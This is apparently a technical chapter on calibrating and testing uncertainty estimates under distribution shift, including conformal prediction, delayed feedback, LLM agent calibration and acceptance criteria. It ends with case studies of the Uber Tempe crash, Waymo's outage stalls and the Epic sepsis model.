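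The researchers tested the method in a simulated two-lane corridor, where one vehicle had to avoid two moving obstacles. They created ten environments in which the obstacles moved toward increasingly different sideways positions, and trained the diffusion model on five of them. The measured condition was the obstacles' average sideways speed over a short initial period.

The standard conformal planner, which used calibration data from a single environment, often violated the safety distance when it could not replan during the run. Using generated errors without the extra margin also led to violations. With the margin, both versions of the method kept coverage at the 90% target and were almost perfectly safe in all ten environments. When the vehicle replanned at every step, even the weaker methods had fewer collisions, so part of the safety came from replanning rather than the uncertainty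 estimate.

Planning took about 42 milliseconds per step without generated errors and under half a second with them. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but the simulator's time step was an eighth of a second, so a vehicle that took nearly half a second to plan would fall behind.

The test was also fairly easy, because four of the five unfamiliar environments lay between ones the diffusion model had trained on. A single number described the whole shift, so the method would generate the same errors whether sideways speed on a real pavement rose by the same amount because of ice or because of a street party. The method does not yet cover several shifts in one run, or reactions to the vehicle's own plan.

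### When the feedback is late, hidden or altered

Adaptive updates and drift tests both need outcomes. A forecast of where a pedestrian will be in two seconds gets its answer almost at once, but the hospital may discover a wrong delivery only days later. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse an update for outcomes that arrive τ rounds late:

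α_{t+τ} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

When feedback arrives τ rounds late, the stream can be split into τ separate sequences, each updated once every τ rounds. With a delay of 20 rounds, the ten misses in twenty rounds each affect a different sequence. The working rate drops to 0.091 in ten sequences and rises to 0.101 in the other ten, whereas prompt feedback would have brought it down to 0.02. If half the sets kept missing, the sequences would take 400 rounds to reach 0.02. The bound on the long-run average also becomes 20 times looser.

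El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay in observing outcomes by the time over which past errors remain informative. If outcomes take two days and a storm lasts half a day, the ratio is 4, and each correction arrives after the weather has changed. If snow lies for two weeks, the ratio is 1/7, and the feedback is still useful. In their simulations, this ratio explained performance well when errors resembled recent ones, but less well when the environment switched between distinct states.

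The robot's actions can hide outcomes. Suppose it waits in 40 of 100 encounters, so nobody learns where those pedestrians would have gone if it had continued. Its circles missed in three of the other 60 encounters and would have missed in 12 of the 40 where it waited. The true miss rate is 15%, but the recorded rate is 5%. An adaptive update using only the recorded cases raises the working rate from 0.10 to 0.13 and shrinks the circles. With all 100 outcomes, it would have lowered the working rate to 0.05. The engineers can conclude from the records only that the true miss rate is between 3% and 43%.

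To narrow this range, the robot could creep forward in a random tenth of the cases where it would normally wait, provided it can still stop instantly. Each of these outcomes then counts ten times in the estimate. Where even creeping is unsafe, the outcomes stay unknown, and engineers should not record them as successes.

Human intervention can change the outcome being forecast. Suppose the model correctly gives each of 100 pedestrians an 80% chance of stepping out. After seeing the forecasts, the operator sounds the horn at half of the pedestrians, and only 10% of those step out. The records show 45 people stepping out instead of 80, so the model looks badly overconfident. If engineers lower its forecasts to 45% to match the records, the operator may stop using the horn, and 80% would then step out. A sepsis model has the same problem when its warning leads to treatment that prevents the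 sepsis.

Engineers should log the time of every operator intervention and treat what would have happened without it as unknown. If the robot is slow enough to be safe without the operator's help, hiding the forecast from the operator in a sample of encounters would give cleaner labels.

### Choosing a method, and when to stop

The table matches each situation to a method. Several can occur at once, and then the conditions for all of them apply.

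| Situation | Method | What must be true | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs become more or less common | Reweight by input | The relation is unchanged | Small effective sample size, infinite sets, or an alarm from the error test |
| Outcomes become more or less common | Reweight by outcome | Each outcome looks the same as before | A labelled sample contradicts the estimated frequencies |
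| Any change of limited size | Worst-case margin | The limit is right | Too many misses, or a robot that can't move |
| A measurable condition drives the change | Generated errors plus a margin | The condition captures the shift, and there are data from similar conditions | A value outside the tested range, or too many misses |
| The relation changes and outcomes arrive promptly | Adaptive conformal inference | The system can afford the misses it learns from | A working rate near zero, or a cluster of misses |
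| New kinds of outcome appear | Add them to the list, then retrain and recalibrate | Someone labels the new cases | Frequent use of "other" |
| Outcomes are late, hidden or altered | Fixed cautious margin while engineers collect clean labels | The margin covers the change | The range of possible miss rates extends above the target |

A robot should stop relying on its mistakes to adapt when those mistakes would cause too much harm. On the icy pavement, adaptive conformal inference took ten misses to lower its working rate to 0.02. If one miss in 50 leads to a collision, those ten misses cause 0.2 collisions on average. A team that accepts at most 0.01 collisions can allow only half a miss on average, so the robot can't learn about ice this way. It has to switch to a margin that the engineers have already tested on ice, or stop.

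The robot should also move to a safe place and stop when it has no calibration data for what it sees, when its prediction set leaves no safe path, or when the error test raises an alarm that reweighting can't account for. If outcomes arrive only after the conditions have changed again, the robot shouldn't keep going just because it expects the estimate to adapt.

A stopped robot collects no outcomes, so it can't determine by itself when to start again. An operator could drive it at walking pace while the model makes predictions that nobody acts on. About a hundred labelled encounters on the ice would give a reasonably stable radius. These data would describe how pedestrians react to a slow robot driven by a person, so the robot should restart at walking pace.

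## Testing uncertainty estimates before and during deployment

Before the robot returns to the pavement, someone has to accept or reject its uncertainty estimates. Suppose the hospital's safety manager has to decide, and the test report gives a single figure: the 90% prediction circles covered 90% of pedestrians. Even if that figure is correct, it may be a poor guide to how reliable the estimates will be during next month's deliveries. The manager needs to know who was in the test, whether they were real people, when the errors occurred and how many independent cases the test included.

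### Splitting the data

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives the basic rule that the test data should relate to the training data in the same way as the cases the system will meet in use. If the robot will meet new pedestrians, it should be tested on people who appear nowhere in the training or calibration data.

A common shortcut is to shuffle all the rows (single records, such as one encounter) and split them at random into training and test sets. Suppose the logs contain ten encounters with each of 100 commuters, and 60% of the rows go into training. Almost every commuter in the test set also appears in the training set, so the model has already learned some of their habits. Little's *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* describes the same problem in medicine, where a complex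 model learns a link between a patient's identity and diagnosis and so seems more accurate than it is.

Lawal and colleagues measured how the choice of calibration data affects conformal intervals. They predicted the remaining life of turbofan engines, aiming for 95% coverage, and drew the calibration data either from whole engines kept out of training or from random rows of the training engines' data. On unseen engines, split conformal intervals covered 96% of cases when calibrated on whole engines and 90% when calibrated on random rows. In the worst band of remaining life, coverage was 90% with whole engines and 78% with random rows. The row-based intervals were also about a quarter narrower, which would look like an improvement in a test on more random rows.

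The right split depends on the claim.

| Claim | What to keep out of training and calibration |
|---|---|
| The circles work for new pedestrians | Whole people |
| The robot can predict unfamiliar cleaning machines | Whole machines, including some types |
| The system will work at another hospital | Whole sites |
| The estimates will hold next winter | The most recent period |

Coverage can differ greatly between sites. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), four of five kidney-disease models met a 90% coverage target on test data from the original source. On a second group of patients, used as a stress test, all five had coverage between 20% and 25%. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) held out each of four groups of sepsis patients in turn. Coverage varied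 substantially and came close to the target only after calibration with labels from the held-out group. A hospital adopting a model from elsewhere should therefore expect to collect some labels of its own.

Evidence from brain recordings is harder to interpret. *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings* (Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found that every method fell well short of its target coverage on unseen patients in a six-class task. But with an 80% target, the standard method covered only 53% of cases even on a random split, where it should have worked, so something other than the change of patients must have contributed to the shortfall.

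Using different people for training, calibration and testing doesn't make the data exchangeable. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026), which studies automatic checks of identity photographs, separated people this way, but coverage still had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points across test subjects.

### Simulated and real participants

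Simulated users and partners make large tests cheap, but their behaviour may differ from people's. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The same agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. A confidence score calibrated with the simulator that gave the highest completion rate could therefore be about 14 percentage points too high with real customers.

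The simulated users were easier to serve than people. They were less likely to complain and tended to give all the details at once. For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In a small trial, asking a simulator to behave more like a person made some features more realistic but worsened the overall match with people.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that tests with simulated users underestimated an agent's success with people on some tasks and overestimated it on others. They chose 18 tasks so that the agent's average success rate with simulated users was 50%, and its average with people in the United States was 45.2%. The differences were larger within groups of tasks. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with simulated users, and only 39% of the time on tasks with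 a simulated success rate of 60%. Part of the gap on the never-completed tasks may be chance, since the researchers classified tasks from five simulated runs, and an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task fails five times in a row about a third of the time.

The simulator also represented some people better than others. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success, measured at each level of difficulty, was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

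The labels for success also need checking. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged 70.6% of the conversations the benchmark labeled failures to be successful, and 33% of those it labeled successes to be failures or only partly successful. The same confidence score could therefore be calibrated against either the benchmark's labels or people's judgments and badly wrong against the other.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. For the booking agent, that set should include hurried staff and visitors who don't know the ward's name. The manager should set confidence thresholds using only the results from the tests with people.

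### Calibration along a run

A test of the booking agent also has to cover the whole run, because calibrated confidence in each step doesn't ensure calibrated confidence in the task. Lin and colleagues propose trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). At each checkpoint, which in their experiments is every step, the agent gives the probability that the whole task will succeed. The evaluator then pools the forecasts from all checkpoints and runs, and computes their ordinary ECE using each run's final outcome.

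This pooled figure can hide large errors. Suppose a bin contains 100 early and 100 late forecasts of 60%, and 80 of the early ones and 40 of the late ones belong to successful runs. The bin's success rate is then 60% and its error is zero, even though the agent was 20 points underconfident early on and 20 points overconfident later.

Lin and colleagues found this pattern when they tested Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, on 300 questions that required searching several documents. The model could take up to six steps per question and answered 65.7% correctly. The gap in the table is stated confidence minus success rate, in percentage points. The last column shows the gap after the researchers recalibrated all the forecasts together.

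| Step | Runs that reached it | Stated confidence | Success rate | Gap | Gap after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49.0% | 65.7% | −17 | −7 |
| 2 | 299 | 63.4% | 65.9% | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | 256 | 84.2% | 68.0% | +16 | +1 |
| 4 | 55 | 62.4% | 34.5% | +28 | +26 |
| 5 | 29 | 55.9% | 27.6% | +28 | +32 |
| 6 | 15 | 45.3% | 13.3% | +32 | +41 |

Recalibration reduced TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late forecasts as overconfident as before. The worst step's calibration error would not reliably reveal this overconfidence, because small groups have large errors by chance. In Lin and colleagues' simulation of a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the worst step's error was typically 2.2 times the pooled error. The signed gap is more informative, and evaluators can report it even for small groups if they also give the counts.

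### Comparison with the step number

A forecast should also give the operator more information than how long the run has lasted. Lin and colleagues therefore fitted a baseline that uses only the current step number. It must not use the run's final length, because that partly reveals the outcome. In the question task, runs that finished in three steps succeeded 77.1% of the time, while those that reached the six-step limit succeeded 13.3% of the time.

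The table includes two more models on ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps.

| Model and task | Tasks completed | Stated confidence: TC-ECE | Stated confidence: AUROC | Step number: TC-ECE | Step number: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 65.7% | 0.125 | 0.591 | 0.046 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household tasks | 51.4% | 0.209 | 0.533 | 0.021 | 0.755 |
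| Llama 3.1 8B, household tasks | 31.7% | 0.650 | 0.293 | 0.009 | 0.768 |

In the household tasks, successful runs tended to finish early, so a run still going at step 40 was probably failing. The agents' stated confidence did not reflect this pattern, which was visible from the step number. Llama's confidence tended to be higher in runs that failed, so ranking runs by it was worse than ranking them at random. Recalibration reduced Llama's TC-ECE to below 0.001, but only by making nearly every forecast the same.

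Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger commercial model, answered 71.7% of the questions correctly and had a TC-ECE of 0.248. Its confidence ranked runs significantly better than the step number, which was no better than chance, but its probabilities were much less accurate. Late overconfidence appeared in all four experiments, although Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 checkpoints. The long runs used small models, so these results don't show how a leading model would behave over 50 steps.

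TC-ECE gives long runs more weight. Llama completed 31.7% of its tasks, but those runs supplied only 11% of its checkpoints. Lin and colleagues therefore also report a version that weights every run equally. They advise evaluators not to let the estimate control the agent during the test, because an agent that stops whenever its confidence is low never reaches the late steps where that confidence may be wrong.

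### How much data a claim needs

The Beta distribution that Binny and Dixit use can also help to choose the number of calibration runs. With 99 independent runs and a 90% target, coverage has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so roughly one calibration set in twenty gives coverage below 85%. About 900 runs would reduce the standard deviation to 1 point. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) reports similar variation in practice for teams of language-model agents. Across 20 repeated splits between calibration and test questions, coverage at a 90% target had a standard deviation of 1.1 to 2.4 points, depending on the subject.

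Coverage measured on a test set is only an estimate of true coverage. If the circles cover 90 of 100 new pedestrians, the manager can be 95% confident only that true coverage is above about 84%. If they cover 900 of 1,000, that lower limit rises to about 88%.

Estimating the rate of rare failures takes far more data. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate when no failures are observed, which is close to 3/n.

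| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

A system that only just meets the claim will nearly always fail such a test. Even if the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, there is about a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 trials. The engineers should decide in advance whether one failure ends the test or extends it, because continuing until the result looks good would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

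All these counts assume independence. When each of several people or partners supplies m cases, and two cases from the same one have a correlation of ρ, a common approximation for the effective number of cases is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose 300 encounters without a failure come from ten commuters, with 30 each. If encounters with the same commuter have a correlation of 0.1, the 300 provide only as much information as about 77 independent encounters, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 4%. If each commuter either always causes a failure or never does, there are only ten independent trials and the limit is 26%. More encounters with the same ten people wouldn't help much, because at a correlation of 0.1 the total can never provide more information than 100 independent encounters.

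Robots that share software and weather have the same problem. If 100 robots each make one trial a day, and failures on the same day have a correlation of 0.05, the test needs about 180,000 trials instead of 30,000. A test without failures can't reveal this correlation. The engineers could estimate it from near misses or prediction errors instead, but those may be less correlated than failures are.

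### Monitoring in use

After release, the hospital should track coverage separately for each group and prediction horizon, and the signed gap for each range of steps. Coverage can differ widely between groups. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), sets with a 90% target covered about 99% of people aged 18 to 39 but only 82% of those aged 60 or over. When the system gave people in the older group a single answer, it was wrong 44% of the time, although it might have seemed suitably cautious because it referred 59% of that group to a clinician.

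Giving each group its own threshold restored 90% coverage, and the system then referred 71% of the older group. This correction needs enough data in every group. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) found that separate thresholds for 12 groups helped some of them but widened the overall gap, because thresholds based on few cases were unstable.

Small groups also cause false alarms. Even if true coverage is 90%, coverage in a sample of 100 cases falls below 84% about 2% of the time. With twenty independent groups, about a third of checks would flag at least one group. The hospital could investigate a first alarm with a larger sample and restrict the robot immediately only if the misses are dangerous.

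Operators can detect a problem before outcomes are known by tracking how often robots ask for help. If many robots ask at once, they may have encountered the same unfamiliar event. A gradual fall in requests could mean that the robots have improved or that they have become overconfident, so operators should review a random sample of cases in which the robots didn't ask.

If disagreement between models or agents falls after an update, the new versions may simply share more training data. The team should compare how often unanimous answers are wrong before and after the update.

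The hospital should record whether each intervention came in time and how the task ended, as well as failures that nobody caught. If 90% of tasks succeed after an operator takes over, the takeovers helped only if fewer would have succeeded without them. Where mistakes are minor and reversible, the system can let the agent continue in a random tenth of the cases it would normally hand over, and compare the results with those of the cases it does hand over.

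The timing of a warning also matters. In Lin and colleagues' household tasks, the first error came on average about a third of the way through the run for Qwen and a fifth of the way for Llama, and both models reported over 84% confidence in their action at those steps. Fewer than one in ten of the runs with an error succeeded. A warning near the end of a run could have been accurate but too late to help.

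### Acceptance criteria

The manager should set the criteria before seeing the results. The thresholds below are examples for the robot and the booking agent, and other uses would need different ones.

| Criterion | Result that fails it |
|---|---|
| The test uses people, partners, sites and periods that the claim treats as new | Any of them also appears in the training or calibration data |
| Coverage for new people is at least 87%, with 95% confidence | The lower limit is below 87%, even if measured coverage is 90% |
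| Measured coverage is at least 85% in every listed group, with 400 independent cases in each | One group is below 85% or has too few cases |
| Stated confidence exceeds success by at most 10 points at late steps | The gap is larger, as in all four of Lin and colleagues' experiments |
| The forecast beats the step number on both the Brier score and AUROC | The confidence interval for either difference includes zero |
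| AUROC for failed tasks is at least 0.7 | A lower value, such as the 0.685 that was the best result in Oh and colleagues' tests |
| Success with simulated users is within 5 points of success with people | A larger gap, after which only results with people count |
| Serious failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence | One failure in the planned 30,000 trials, or fewer than 30,000 effective trials |
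| Eight operators can handle the requests in the busiest hour | More than 160 requests in that hour |
| Interventions prevent more harm than they cause | Runs that were handed over do no better than similar runs that continued |

If the system updates its thresholds during use, the test should replay the data in time order with the updates running. If the engineers change the estimator after a failed test, those test cases have become development data, and the next test should use people who were not in the earlier one.

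A project can continue even if the estimates fail a criterion. If coverage is adequate for staff in daylight but not for visitors, the manager can accept the estimates for the staff entrance and require an operator to drive the robot at the visitors' entrance until the new version passes its own test.

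## Tracing deployment failures to missing sources of uncertainty

A system can meet every acceptance criterion and still fail in use because the model had no input for whatever changed, or because it gave a warning that nobody could act on. Recalibration won't fix either problem, though engineers may try it if they conclude that the model was overconfident. Asking four questions in order helps to locate the fault.

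1. What varied? Compare the event with the cases in which the system worked.
2. Did the model represent it? Check the inputs, the list of possible outcomes and the data against the inventory of sources.
3. Did the estimate move? Look in the logs for lower confidence, a wider set, disagreement or unstable labels before the failure.
4. Could anyone act on it? Find out who or what received the warning, how much time was left and what they could do.

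If the answer to the second question is no, fixing the failure requires new data, inputs or outcomes. If the model represented the source of uncertainty but the estimate didn't change, the estimator or its calibration is at fault. If the estimate changed but nobody could respond, the design, staffing or procedure is at fault. Investigators should answer all four questions, because one failure can have several causes.

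Hindsight makes it harder to trace a failure to a missing source of uncertainty. Every model leaves out some variable, so investigators who find one missing also need evidence that including it would have changed the result. They can sometimes get this evidence by replaying the event with one thing changed, as with a team of language-model agents. Companies also have reasons to blame unusual conditions for their failures, so it helps to separate what an account documents from what a reader infers.

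### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with an experimental driving system, which one operator supervised from behind the wheel. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, includes a timeline of how the software classified the woman.

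| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
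| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For example, it assumed that a vehicle in a lane would follow the lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the past positions, so a person walking steadily could appear stationary. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second would cover 3.5 metres, about the width of a lane, in 2.5 seconds.

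The software's list of possible goals for pedestrians away from a crosswalk also left out crossing the road. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, which it never did in this case. Uber's test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. The operators' training covered people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators had reported such crossings. Uber therefore knew about this source of uncertainty but had not included it in the list of goals.

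The NTSB doesn't report class probabilities, so it is unclear whether a numerical estimate of uncertainty changed. The class labels did change, and those changes could plausibly have served as a warning. Within the software's limits on braking, the car needed about 41 metres to stop from 44 miles per hour, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. The label had changed several times by then, but the software didn't predict the collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. A rule to slow down for any nearby object whose label kept changing might have prevented the crash. It might also have made the car brake for many harmless objects, so engineers would have had to test it on recorded drives.

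An ensemble of path predictors probably wouldn't have shown the gap if every member used the same goals and discarded the same history. Overall conformal coverage wouldn't have shown it either, because it can stay high even when the prediction sets miss everyone in a rare group, such as people crossing away from a crosswalk. Engineers could have found the problem by measuring coverage separately for objects that had recently changed class, if the recorded drives included such crossings.

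Even after the software predicted the collision, it didn't brake. Uber was worried about false alarms, so its engineers had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking. The software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the hardest braking the software was allowed to use could no longer prevent the crash, and the engineers had designed the software not to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The software sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman.

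The operator had looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking towards where she had put it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash. It named her failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause.

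It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of protection against automation complacency as contributing factors. Automation complacency is people's tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. The company could have used them to estimate how often its human backup was not paying attention.

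The strongest evidence that design mattered more than uncertainty estimates comes from the Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off because the two systems' radars could interfere and their brake commands could conflict. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system avoided a collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, but when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy, a standard XC90 either avoided it or slowed significantly.

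Uber then changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the braking delay, left Volvo's braking system on and put a second operator in each car. In Uber's simulation, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Because Uber made several changes, this result doesn't show how much the better path predictions contributed.

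### San Francisco, 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic signals across San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described videos of several cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that this is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo says the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests and a backlog, and the resulting delays added to congestion in some places.

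The power supply varied, and the cars could represent its local effect, which was a dark traffic signal. Their uncertainty apparently rose, since they asked for help. Each request may have been sensible for a single car, but many cars asked at once, and the procedure couldn't handle that many requests. The earlier calculation of operator capacity showed that an average workload can hide this problem.

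A calibration check on individual cars would also miss their tendency to ask for help at the same time. Suppose a fleet has 300 cars, and each has a 2% chance of asking for help in any five-minute period. The fleet makes six requests per period on average. In one of every 1,000 periods, a shared event raises each car's chance to 30%, which produces about 90 requests. The long-run average rises only from 6 to 6.08, but the variance roughly doubles, from 6 to 13. Engineers could therefore detect the tendency by tracking the variance of the fleet's requests.

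This works only if the records include a shared event. Waymo writes that its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages, so its records may have shown the same pattern on a smaller scale. If they didn't, the company could have simulated a large outage and counted the requests. Waymo also says that it introduced the procedure as a precaution early in its deployment and is now adapting it to the fleet's current size, which suggests that the procedure became unsuitable as the fleet grew.

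The account omits the number of requests, the waiting times and how often remote staff changed a car's plan. If staff almost always agreed with the car, most requests caused delay without improving safety, but if they often disagreed, letting cars proceed without asking could be dangerous. The 7,000 crossings don't show which is true. Even if all were safe and independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be about 1 in 2,300. They weren't independent, because the cars shared software and drove in the same city on the same day.

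Waymo responded by updating the whole fleet with information about regional outages, so that cars can cross dark signals more decisively. This makes the shared cause an input, but it wouldn't necessarily help with a different shared cause, such as a mobile network failure. For those, operators need a fleet-wide rule, such as sending no more cars into an area once many cars there have asked for help for the same reason.

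Stopped cars can also delay one another. According to a commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, some robotaxis blocked others. Remote staff might have had to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. A model of waiting times would therefore need the cars' positions as well as the number of requests.

City officials' actions support the claim that conditions were exceptional. According to Waymo, police directed traffic by hand and the city's emergency department advised residents to stay at home. The company then paused its service, told its cars to pull over and returned them to depots in waves. The cars could therefore stop in a safe place, but it was harder to recognise early enough that the whole fleet needed to do so.

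### The Epic sepsis model

Early treatment of sepsis saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had built and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. At an alert threshold of 6, the model identified 33% of the patients with sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were correct. In 1,000 such hospitalisations, about 70 would involve sepsis. The model would flag about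 190 hospitalisations, including 23 of those 70, and miss the other 47.

Part of the disagreement with Epic was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher on the study said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. He considered Epic's definition, which used billing codes alone, too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. A model that performs well by its developer's definition can therefore perform badly by the definition its users apply.

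The first version also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a high score may reflect their suspicion instead of giving an early warning. Suppose doctors order antibiotics for 60% of patients who will meet the criteria for sepsis and for 10% of the others. Ranking patients only by whether they have an order gives an AUROC of 0.75. Before doctors place any orders, all patients are tied in this ranking, so the AUROC is 0.5.

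Evidence from real patients fits this explanation. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Kamran and colleagues that tested the first version of the model. The model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the researchers used only predictions made before treatment began. The antibiotic input may not have caused the whole decline, because patients whose sepsis doctors haven't yet recognised may also be harder to identify from any data.

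In terms of the four questions, the timing of doctors' suspicion varied, and the model represented it misleadingly. The score could rise after doctors had acted, when an alert was least useful. An ensemble trained on the same inputs and labels would probably have learned the same pattern. A conformal set could have met its coverage target, since that guarantee doesn't require the score to give early warning. A simple test could reveal the problem: evaluate only the predictions made before the first relevant order, at the hospital that will use them.

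The COVID-19 pandemic also changed which patients hospitals treated and how. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts before and during the pandemic. Alert counts alone can't explain such a shift, because a rise could mean more sepsis, more patients whose viral illness resembles sepsis, or a sicker mix of patients after hospitals postponed routine operations. Hospitals could detect an unusual number of alerts immediately, but they would need to review cases to know whether the alerts were still accurate.

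### Epic's second version

In 2022, Epic released a revised model that hospitals can train on their own patients, with changes intended to correct the earlier problems. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The ranges below show the lowest and highest results among those systems. For the last row, the researchers set each threshold to identify 60% of sepsis cases.

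| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version did better in every system, and its AUROC was broadly consistent with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test (which helps detect severe illness).

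Hospitals still can't copy one another's alert thresholds, because the score needed to identify 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals. A hospital that needs a threshold of 14 but uses 37 could miss many patients. The model also can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the study excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases. The reported accuracy doesn't cover those patients, and a hospital needs another way to find them.

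Alerts can also change the outcomes that researchers use to judge them. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, so a false alert can be recorded as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their 2026 study but note that sepsis rates stayed similar to earlier ones, which makes a large effect less likely.

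Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from doctors. In 198,494 encounters at a Massachusetts health system, the AUROC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, the definition the hospitals had used to train the model, and 0.94 and 0.85 for two other definitions. These results support the finding that the new version ranks patients well, although they come from different hospitals and patients.

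Their results on early warning were less clear. For Sepsis-3, performance didn't fall when they excluded predictions made after orders for cultures or antibiotics. When they kept only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell to 0.75. Another measure, which places more weight on correct alerts, improved from 0.24 to 0.38. So the conclusion that the new version works before doctors recognise sepsis depends partly on which action counts as recognition.

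The scores are also poor probabilities. A score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk, and even with scores rescaled to 0–1, the ECE for Sepsis-3 was 0.05. Only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis, so the average calibration error was larger than the average risk. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alerts, doctors would have to evaluate 8.7 flagged patients on average to find one with sepsis.

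Better predictions don't necessarily save lives. In a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues, cited by Dutta and colleagues, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on Epic's model. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and greater awareness may have led doctors to record milder cases. Wong and colleagues didn't measure the second version's effect on deaths.

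### Zillow's home-buying programme

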